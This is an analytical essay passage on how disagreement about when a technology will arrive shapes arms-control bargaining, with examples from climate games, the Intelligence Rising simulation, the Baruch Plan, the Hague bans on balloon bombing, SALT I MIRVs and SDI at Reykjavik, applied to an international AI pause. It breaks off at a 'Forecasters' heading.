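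The effect of a biased forecast depends on what the winner gets. Yildiz describes a 2007 paper by Andreoni and Madoff, who found in theory and in an experiment that winner-take-all rules magnify optimism and make settlement less likely. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are disputing 100, and a trial would cost them 30 in total. The plaintiff thinks the evidence favours it by 60 to 40, and the defendant thinks the reverse. If the judge will divide the money in proportion to the evidence, the plaintiff expects to receive 60 and the defendant expects to pay 40. The difference of 20 is less than the cost of a trial, so they settle.

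When a trial gives everything to the winner, the plaintiff and the defendant may each be 80 per cent sure of winning. If 100 is at stake, the plaintiff expects to receive 80 and the defendant expects to pay 20. The difference of 60 is more than the trial would cost, so no settlement satisfies both. Similarly, two governments that disagree slightly about who leads in AI might reach a deal if they expect gradual progress, but fail if they expect an intelligence explosion to give the leader everything.

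### Not knowing where the danger begins

Climate negotiators face a related problem because they may have to limit emissions without knowing how much is too much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this with a game in which players contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players knew how much they had to contribute, fear of the catastrophe made cooperation almost certain. This held even when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to contribute to avoid it.

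An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can buy units of restraint for 1 each, and every country loses 20 if the total falls short of what is needed. If they know that 150 units are needed and each buys 15, a country that buys one unit fewer saves 1 and loses 20. No country wants to cut back, so each only has to be confident that the others will take part.

If the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 125 and 175 units, and the countries start with 175, a country that cuts one unit adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This costs it 0.4 on average and saves it 1, so it cuts. The ten countries together lose 4 for every unit cut, but each has reason to keep cutting.

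In this example, cooperation fails once the range of possible thresholds is more than 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg's later working paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and found that players' behaviour changed sharply around it. Reducing uncertainty a little may therefore achieve nothing, while a further small reduction makes an agreement possible.

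Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) compared "gradual" with "dangerous" climate change and found that players contributed more when there was a danger threshold, even if they did not know where it was, though often not enough to avoid crossing it. Players who do not know the threshold also tend to promise less than they think the group needs, and then contribute less than they promised.

A compute cap faces the same difficulty because experts do not know which level of AI capability would be dangerous. A cap set at a round number might still help if governments treated it as the danger point, as climate negotiators did with the 2-degree limit, but it would hold only as long as they believed that crossing it was dangerous.

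*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* gives all ten countries the same uncertainty about the threshold, whereas governments may each be confident of a different one. Suppose five of the countries are sure that 120 units are enough and the other five are sure that 150 are needed, much as a short-timeline government might want a stricter cap. If contributions are voluntary, the effort collapses. The less worried countries have no reason to contribute if the total will reach 120 without them, so the worried ones would have to supply all 150 units themselves, each spending 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

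A binding treaty could still make the deal work. If the worried countries bought 18 units each and the others 12, the total would be 150, and every country would pay less than the 20 it expected to lose otherwise. The worried countries would pay 50% more than the others, a concession by the side that sees the danger as closer.

### Intelligence Rising

Laboratory games leave out most of what governments would argue about. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that includes more of it. Teams play the United States, China and leading AI companies as they compete to build radically transformative AI, the most advanced technology in the game. Each turn, the teams choose up to two policy actions and divide up their research effort, and they may keep either secret. A facilitator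 then decides what happens. Teams can win separately, but in some outcomes everyone loses.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, who came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and training courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance, so the players knew more about AI than most people do.

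Agreements came up repeatedly but were hard to reach and keep. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, by nationalising a company or forming a public-private partnership. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and work on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Company teams tended to stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority in private. When a race went on to the end, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

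This fits the models in which a pause fails without inspection, but it is weak evidence for them. Three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, listed its lessons from memory. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided during play whether a secret project succeeded or a system was safe, so their own views of AI races influenced the results.

The game also removes much of the disagreement about timelines. Every team works through the same set of technologies, so a player who privately expects slow progress still has to react to fast progress. Players came with very different knowledge, and some of the early games were played before ChatGPT existed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players' understanding of AI risk grew over the four years, but they leave the game's effect on players to a separate evaluation. They report that they themselves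 became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and that they found it hard to accept the pace of progress their own game assumed.

They also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that protects the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept that China might win the race. Unlike a lower cap or more inspectors, the guarantee makes losing less bad. In the RAND model described earlier, raising the value of coming second from 2 to 4 would reduce the gain from racing from 2.4 to 1.8, below the shared cost of 2, so each country would hold back if it expected the other to. The two governments would not have to agree about when advanced AI will arrive, but the one that expected to lose would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise.

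## The Baruch Plan and the expected date of the Soviet bomb

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it negotiated with the Soviet Union over whether to put atomic energy under international control. American officials disagreed about how long this monopoly would last, with forecasts ranging from about four years to twenty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI and consider it the closest historical analogy.

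The analogy to AI timelines is inexact because the bomb already existed in 1946, and the dispute was over when the Soviet Union would get one too. Expecting a late date meant expecting a long American lead. People who expected an early date had an argument for a deal, since Washington could trade its monopoly only while it lasted. The State Department's advisers came close to this argument in March 1946, when they wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (text on Atomic Archive) that international control would merely speed up the inevitable loss of the monopoly.

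### Four years or twenty

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, gave various figures, but from November 1945 he usually said twenty years.

Groves based his forecast on a shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain were secretly buying up the world's good ore, and in December 1945 he claimed that their joint trust controlled 97 per cent of world output. He thought the Soviet Union could not exploit its own poor ore quickly without a revolution in extraction techniques. Because he kept the buying secret, people who doubted the forecast could not examine its basis. Secrecy rules had also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing that the Soviet Union could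 find high-grade ore. Zaidi and Dafoe trace President Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) made its own forecasts, which *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists by date.

| Date | Who | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Others could catch up within four years |
| From November 1945 | Groves | Usually twenty years |
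| March 1946 | State Department advisers | A profound change in the American position within five to twenty years |
| October 1946 | ORE | A Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | ORE | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | ORE | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probable |
| 24 August 1949 | ORE | The same as in July 1948 |

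The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. Bush and Conant's estimate was eleven months too early. Groves had estimated twenty years, but the Soviets took less than four.

ORE's forecasts grew more precise but less accurate, although good evidence was coming in. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside the nuclear industry, and the quantity implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE's analysts recognised that this implied two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets had too little ore to supply such reactors, so they concluded that the programme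 was going badly. In fact the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that many officials were so sure of a long American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. An interim detection network was not running routinely until the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. That July, American analysts had signs that the Soviet Union had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant, but they still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

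### What Moscow could know

Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists were much better placed to judge its progress. According to a paper published by the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and a small council of colleagues could evaluate what Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. They could therefore compare their own work with a programme that had succeeded.

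According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, a weak source, Soviet scientists planned to finish in two and a half years, and reactor problems delayed them another eighteen months. The two figures add up to the four years the bomb actually took, if the count starts from Stalin's order. On the planned schedule, a Soviet official in June 1946 would have expected a bomb in about twenty months, while Groves was telling Washington it would take twenty years.

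Stalin also had reasons for doubt. In 1946 his scientists were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with large-scale uranium separation. The American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available from Atomic Archive, mentions that the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed" by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

Moscow could not easily correct the American forecast. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued in 1946 that the Soviet Union's only "two cards" were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Disclosing either would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The United States had its own reason for secrecy, since it had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, a number Truman himself did not know.

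### Who would go first

The State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. The report is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led a board of consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of it.

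The agency would first survey and control raw materials, which meant letting foreigners prospect in the Soviet Union. The United States would hand over its plants, stockpiles and bomb laboratory later, on a schedule that the advisers left to the negotiators. They assured American readers that the facilities in the United States would stay there throughout the transition, so the country would be well placed if the plan collapsed. In another extract on Atomic Archive, they say any acceptable plan must provide such security. They therefore protected the American disagreement payoff at every stage, which left Moscow to bear most of the risk of a collapse.

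Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman appointed to present the American proposal, made it harsher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working and punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect information about Soviet resources and then walk away.

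Baruch also demanded that no country be able to veto punishment for a violation, because he thought there would be no time for debate in the Security Council, where each of the five great powers could block action. A country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but once the agency had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto did not matter, because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war.

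Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of concessions. All countries would renounce atomic weapons, and the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone had a reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was doing.

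Moscow later softened its position on inspection somewhat. In July 1946 Gromyko had called it incompatible with sovereignty (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress). In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his side appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. David Holloway describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to keep Washington from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-looking alternative to the Baruch Plan helped.

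At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the United States no longer had a monopoly on the bomb.

### Did the expected date change what anyone offered?

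The forecasts implied very different prices for the same concession. Suppose the handover to the agency had begun in 1946 and taken five years. If Bush and Conant were right, the American monopoly would have ended by 1948 anyway, so the United States would have given up none of it. If Groves was right, it would have given up about fourteen years. (The arithmetic is an illustration, since the planners never fixed a schedule.)

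American officials split roughly as this predicts. Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information with all countries, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and set up international inspections. Groves told Congress that unless a world agreement could enforceably outlaw atomic weapons, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the country to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades. By the logic of Spaniel's model, they were likely to offer too little because they thought the Soviet programme would take decades.

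But the forecasts may have followed from the policies. Groves had built his authority on the bomb and on control of information about it, and a long forecast supported the policy he already favoured. Other people's views do not fit the prediction that those who expect a short monopoly will be more willing to share control. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. By 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted the most generous American plan, was asking the United States to withdraw from the talks. He no longer believed in Soviet good faith, and there is no sign that he had come to expect a longer monopoly.

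Expecting an early Soviet bomb could also be a reason for war. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, reportedly told an audience that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that America should attack before it did. This is a stark example of the commitment problem, since the Soviet Union could not credibly promise how it would act once it had nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe list American overconfidence among the reasons Washington did not launch a preventive strike. Groves's mistake may have made both a deal and a war less likely.

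On the Soviet side, the prediction is that a country about to catch up will refuse an agreement that would keep it behind. The Baruch Plan would have stopped Soviet work on a bomb while American production continued, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, complained about this. If Soviet scientists kept to their timetable, refusing would mean about two more years of inferiority. In a speech that October, Molotov warned that other countries might answer American bombs with bombs of their own "and perhaps something else".

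This is consistent with the prediction, but it does not establish that timing was the reason for Stalin's refusal. In Holloway's account of the cables, Stalin never justifies his position by the date he expected a bomb. He also thought larger conventional forces could make up for a lack of atomic weapons, so he might have refused even if the bomb had been ten years away.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against using the outcome of the talks as the main evidence, because a single large shock could have changed it. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and acted on them. This is possible for the American side, where people with different forecasts left records of what they wanted. The case cannot show that a shared forecast would have produced a treaty, since Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks would have failed for several other reasons.

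### Other reasons the talks failed

Stalin may already have decided to build a bomb whatever the United States offered. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If so, American forecasts could change what the United States offered but not whether Stalin accepted it. The August 1945 order is weaker evidence than Gromyko's recollection, though, because a government can build a weapon while it negotiates, as the United States was also doing.

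Distrust of inspection was probably enough by itself to defeat the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. This explanation overlaps with the one based on timelines, because inspectors who find a plant help an enemy to bomb it, and that matters most before the owner can retaliate. A country that expects to have a bomb within two years has a particular reason to keep inspectors out until then.

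Washington also had a reason to keep the bomb however long its monopoly lasted. American forces were demobilising quickly, and officials saw the bomb as Europe's main protection against Soviet troops, according to a US Energy Department history from OSTI.

American domestic politics explains much about the Baruch Plan's terms. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and he stressed the veto issue so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise. After mining executives lobbied against international ownership, his team replaced it with a vaguer "dominion" over raw materials. These pressures made the American offer worse, but they cannot explain why Moscow also disliked the earlier version. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk,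 attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That fits both governments' conduct but does not explain why some American officials were willing to give up so much.

The argument for making a deal before a monopoly ends may be weaker for AI than it was for the bomb in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, further weapons add little, so a Soviet arsenal would eventually cancel much of the American advantage. They see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little. A government might accept that its rival will match today's best models within seven months and still expect to keep its lead, because it will have better models by then. Many American officials thought the same way in 1946. They believed the United States would stay ahead in research, production and delivery even after the Soviets had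 a bomb, so they did not see the date of the first Soviet test as a deadline for making a deal.

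## Balloon bombing, multiple warheads and missile defence

In 1946 the atomic bomb already existed, but it was uncertain when a second country would have one. Three other negotiations dealt with bombing from the air (1899 and 1907), missiles with several warheads (1969 to 1972) and American missile defence (1986 and 1987). In each, the weapon was unfinished or barely tested, and some negotiators expected it to matter much sooner than others did.

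### A five-year ban on bombing from balloons

At the first Hague peace conference, in 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar means. No state had much to lose from a ban on balloon bombing, because a free balloon drifted with the wind. In 1849 the Austrians tried to bomb Venice with small balloons, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, finds no attempt to bomb from a balloon in the decades before the conference.

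Many civilian delegates thought powered, steerable flight was a fantasy, but Royse believes the officers among them took it seriously. Count Zeppelin was already building his first rigid airship in Germany. The United States had given Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a man, after his steam-driven model flew three-quarters of a mile. David Schwartz had built an airship for Russia in St Petersburg, but it failed disastrously while his crew was inflating it, and he built his next one in Germany.

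A subcommission voted for the permanent ban almost unanimously. A week later Captain Crozier, the American military delegate, asked for a limit of five years. According to Hull's *Warfare in the Air* (1908), Crozier argued that existing balloons would scatter explosives on soldiers and civilians alike, but that a steerable one might decide a battle at a critical point and so shorten a war. He added that governments could extend the ban if steerable balloons turned out badly. France and Britain supported him. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, held out for at least ten years, then accepted five to make the vote unanimous.

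The five-year term was easy to accept because hardly anyone expected a usable bomber within it. Delegates who thought airships were a fantasy gave up nothing by agreeing, and those who expected them around 1905 gave up very little. Russia, which had no working airship and wanted nobody else to use one, made the only real concession by accepting such a short term. This mattered because the ban took effect in September 1900, so a ten-year version would still have been in force when the second conference met.

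The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists 25 countries that signed in 1899, including Germany, France, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States. Britain is not among them, although its delegate had supported the five-year limit. The ban applied only to wars between countries that had joined it. Russia and Japan had both joined by the time they went to war in 1904, and neither bombed from the air. But Royse points out that they had only drifting balloons, which would almost certainly have fallen into enemy hands, so the treaty may not be why they held back.

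By the summer of 1907 France and Germany had military airships. The French had tried dropping bombs from one in 1905. During the second conference, delegates heard that the French prime minister and war minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in the airship *La Patrie*.

Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and this time Russia opposed it. By Royse's ranking, Russia was now third in air strength, behind France and Germany. It proposed protecting only undefended towns, and its delegate argued that aircraft would hardly do more damage than modern artillery. Britain was well behind in airships and feared losing the protection of the sea, so it wanted a longer ban, until the end of a third peace conference. The conference adopted the British version by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Germany, France and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding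 itself towards some powers while it had to keep developing aircraft because of the others.

Britain and the United States were the only great powers to both sign and ratify the new ban, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did neither. The third peace conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* notes.

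The change between the two conferences fits the earlier bargaining formula, in which a deal can become impossible once both sides expect the technology soon and each hopes to gain from it. The great powers could postpone their disagreement about airships in 1899, but by 1907 they no longer could, and the countries with the best aircraft refused to renew the ban.

Royse argues more simply that governments give up only weapons that do not work. This explains both votes without reference to forecasts, but it does not explain why the delegates argued over the length of the ban in 1899, when nobody had a working bomber. A country whose airship would be ready in seven years could use it for bombing after a five-year ban expired, but not under a permanent one, so the argument over the ban's length was in effect about when such weapons would be ready.

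The reversals by Russia and Britain are harder to explain by timing. Both countries were watching the same airships improve, but they moved in opposite directions. Russia had gained a place among the air powers, while Britain had more to lose than most from a weapon that could cross the sea. Their decisions depended at least as much on who would have the weapon as on when it would be ready.

A short AI pause could run into the same problem as the 1899 ban. Governments will sign a two-year pause most readily if they all expect nothing decisive to happen in that time, but then the pause prevents very little.

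### Multiple warheads in SALT I

The United States was already flight-testing MIRVs when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began in November 1969. A MIRV is a set of warheads that travel on one missile and then separate towards different targets. MIRVs allowed a country to double or triple its warheads without building another missile. They also rewarded striking first, because a few missiles with many accurate warheads could destroy a much larger number of enemy missiles in their silos.

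*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) is the main account used here. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. The Soviet Union was behind, though the CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet programme that month.

American officials had a forecast of how long their lead would last. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated in 1969 that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. The 400 such missiles would then carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for every American land-based missile. Gerard Smith, who ran the agency and led the American delegation, took this as a reason to stop at once and proposed freezing both missiles and missile defences where they were. The State Department leaned the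 same way. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, advised that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defence would serve American security best.

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, received the same forecast and worked to prevent a ban. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969, Nixon calls the freeze a "gimmick" and tells his advisers to assume that the Soviets will cheat. So the argument inside the American government was less about the date than about what to do with the years before it. Smith thought the United States could trade its temporary advantage for a permanent limit, while Nixon wanted to keep the advantage and hoped that American technology would stay ahead.

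The two sides also had limited time to agree on a ban they could verify. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a country had tested enough to trust the weapon, a rival could count the warheads on each missile only through on-site inspections, which Moscow would not allow.

In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, with on-site inspection. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment, but not testing, without inspection. The United States was close to finishing its tests, and did so that summer, so a test ban would have hardly constrained it while keeping the Soviets from developing a reliable MIRV. The Soviet version would have stopped American production while letting the Soviets run the tests they still needed.

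Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger proposed a MIRV ban because Congress wanted one, and added the inspections so that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that critics could fairly call the proposal unreasonable.

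The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. The Soviets could keep more missiles, but the Americans had more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700 according to a letter from Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Neither side conceded anything on MIRVs. The United States accepted a lower ceiling on launchers than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union accepted limits on offensive missiles, though it had first wanted to settle missile defence separately.

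This resembled the trade described in the section on patience, in which each side gets what it values at a different time. The Americans kept the better weapon for the next few years, while the Soviets kept more and larger missiles, which would become much more valuable once they had MIRVs of their own. Kieninger does not say that Moscow planned it this way. He works mainly from American records, so the Soviet forecast needed for the comparison is largely unknown.

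The Soviet Union flight-tested MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and began deploying them in 1974, four years earlier than the American forecast. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. By the spring of 1973 Kissinger wanted limits. One option in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Kissinger 1973) was a freeze under which the Soviets would have no land-based MIRVs and the United States would keep its own. The Soviets had no reason to accept this a few months before their first tests.

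Kissinger assured senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was right, since the United States still had more strategic warheads in 1977. His mistake concerned the years after that, when the larger Soviet missiles made American silos look vulnerable. A government that judges a deal only over its term will tend to make this mistake.

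The American position has a good explanation that does not depend on forecasts. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, states that the United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles, its next submarine missile was years away, and Soviet forces were growing. MIRVs were its only active programme, so giving them up would have left it with nothing to offset the Soviet build-up. The American military also wanted MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet missile defences. The notes attribute the failure to limit MIRVs to Moscow's rejection of inspection. Officials wrote them to defend the agreement, so they are better evidence of American worries than of Soviet intentions.

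Nobody can say whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze, because Nixon forbade him to propose it. The Soviet delegates never raised MIRVs in the preliminary talks either, and Smith guessed that they were waiting for Congress to force the issue.

A country ahead in AI could make an offer much like the American one of April 1970, such as proposing a ban on very large training runs just after finishing its own. A rival would be right to ask which steps the leader had already completed.

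### Missile defence at Reykjavik and after

In May 1972 the two governments also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two small missile defence sites and prohibited the testing of defences based in space. On 23 March 1983 Reagan, by then president, asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars".

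Reagan said in the speech that the work might not be finished by the end of the century and would probably take decades. Others in his administration were more hopeful, and by early 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was pressing for an early decision to deploy a first layer by the mid-1990s. But in April 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of intensive research just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work.

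Soviet scientists were sceptical of SDI from the start. A group that included the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev argued publicly that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with decoys, extra missiles and attacks on the satellites, at a small fraction of the cost. But Soviet weapons designers had a reason to take SDI seriously, because it helped them win money for their own space weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, worried more than his scientists did. Days before he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race, according to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev.

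At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range missiles and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but only if Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Earlier that year the Soviets had proposed that both countries promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 years, and Reagan had offered about seven and a half. At Reykjavik both sides accepted ten.

The talks broke down over what the United States could do during the ten years. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory, and Reagan insisted on the right to test outside it. Both leaders gave up the largest arms reductions ever discussed over this limit, even if SDI was decades away. Reagan expected the restriction to kill the programme politically, because Congress would not keep funding weapons that nobody could test. Gorbachev thought that testing in space would lead to deployment. They could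 agree on when the restrictions would end without agreeing on when the weapon would be ready, but they still had to settle what counted as research in the meantime.

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished these missiles and placed no limits on SDI. Gorbachev also accepted the larger cut, since the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

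A Soviet leader who believed that SDI would fail or come very late would see little loss in making the concession. The influential physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, told a forum in Moscow in mid-February that SDI was a "Maginot line in space" and that the government should untie the package. The disagreement about SDI then helped the two sides reach a deal, because Reagan kept a programme he believed in and Gorbachev could accept that if he no longer expected it to work.

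Soviet scientists had been making much the same argument since 1983, so this account does not explain why Gorbachev acted in February 1987. Several other reasons do. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, so removing them was valuable whatever happened to SDI. Gorbachev needed an agreement to justify his domestic reforms, and the Iran–Contra scandal was weakening Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Congress was also resisting tests that would break the ABM Treaty, which gave Moscow some of what it wanted without Soviet concessions.

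Soviet behaviour after the concession also suggests that doubts about SDI were only part of the reason for it. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a large test platform for its own space weapons, but the platform failed to reach orbit. The Soviet government also kept linking cuts in long-range missiles to missile defence until September 1989. If Gorbachev had been sure that SDI would fail, he could have dropped that link in 1987 too. Instead, he first dropped the link where a deal was most useful to him and the risk was lowest.

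### Hindsight, selection and the talks that never began

In 1969 the Americans forecast that the Soviets would take up to nine years to catch up, so someone who believed the forecast could reasonably have expected a long lead. That confidence is easy to call foolish in hindsight, because the Soviets caught up quickly. Kissinger himself said in late 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs in 1969 and 1970. Hindsight is also a weakness of Royse's account of 1899, which he wrote in 1928, after German airships had bombed London. Since no delegate mentioned a particular powered airship in the debates, he had to infer much of what they expected from the state of the engineering.

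Timing was also plainly important in all three cases, so they cannot show how often it matters. The 1899 conference provides a check, because the delegates also discussed gas shells and submarines. No army had a practical gas shell, and Captain Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected to a ban on the same ground as Crozier, that it was too early to judge. Yet 24 of the 26 countries signed a ban with no time limit, and Britain accepted it in 1907, though it did not survive the First World War. Uncertainty about when a weapon would be ready therefore did not always lead to a short ban. On submarines, the delegates divided over who would benefit. The Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway defended them as weapons of the weak, and a vote on prohibiting them went ten to nine and produced no agreement.

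Evidence is also missing because some negotiations never took place. In 1968 President Johnson hoped to open missile talks with Moscow, and the diplomat Raymond Garthoff believes that he would have been prepared to propose a complete MIRV ban. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, and by the time they began, the American MIRV tests were well advanced. Before the 1907 conference, at least four European powers announced that they would not discuss limits on armaments, and the delegates only recommended further study.

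Governments whose expectations are furthest apart may never negotiate, or may leave the hardest subject off the agenda, so historians have no offers to compare. The record of past negotiations therefore tends to make differences in expectations look easier to bridge than they are.

| Negotiation | What the sides expected at the time | Result | Who conceded | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
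| Air bombing, 1899 | Many civilians thought powered flight a fantasy; some officers expected useful airships within years | Five-year ban, which most great powers signed | Russia, which had wanted a permanent ban, then ten years | Governments give up only weapons that do not work |
| Air bombing, 1907 | Most great powers saw airships as a weapon already at hand | Longer ban, without France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Russia | None of the leading air powers | Countries voted according to their own air strength |
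| MIRVs, 1969–72 | Americans expected Soviet MIRVs by 1978; the Soviet forecast is largely unknown | No limit on warheads; Soviet deployment from 1974 | Nobody on MIRVs; the US accepted fewer launchers | MIRVs were the only active American programme, and Moscow refused inspection |
| Missile defence, 1986–87 | Reagan expected decades of work, and some advisers a first layer by the mid-1990s; Soviet scientists expected cheap countermeasures to defeat it | No deal at Reykjavik; a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, with SDI unrestricted | Gorbachev, who dropped the link to SDI for those missiles | Gorbachev wanted the Pershing missiles gone and needed a deal for domestic reasons |

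## What governments, companies and forecasters say they expect

Forecasts in 2026 differ by more than those in the earlier examples, which were three and fifteen years. One group of forecasters gives about even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, while a large expert panel's median date for something similar is 2050. Governments rarely give dates, so outsiders have to infer their expectations from speeches, Party journals and budgets.

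### Forecasters

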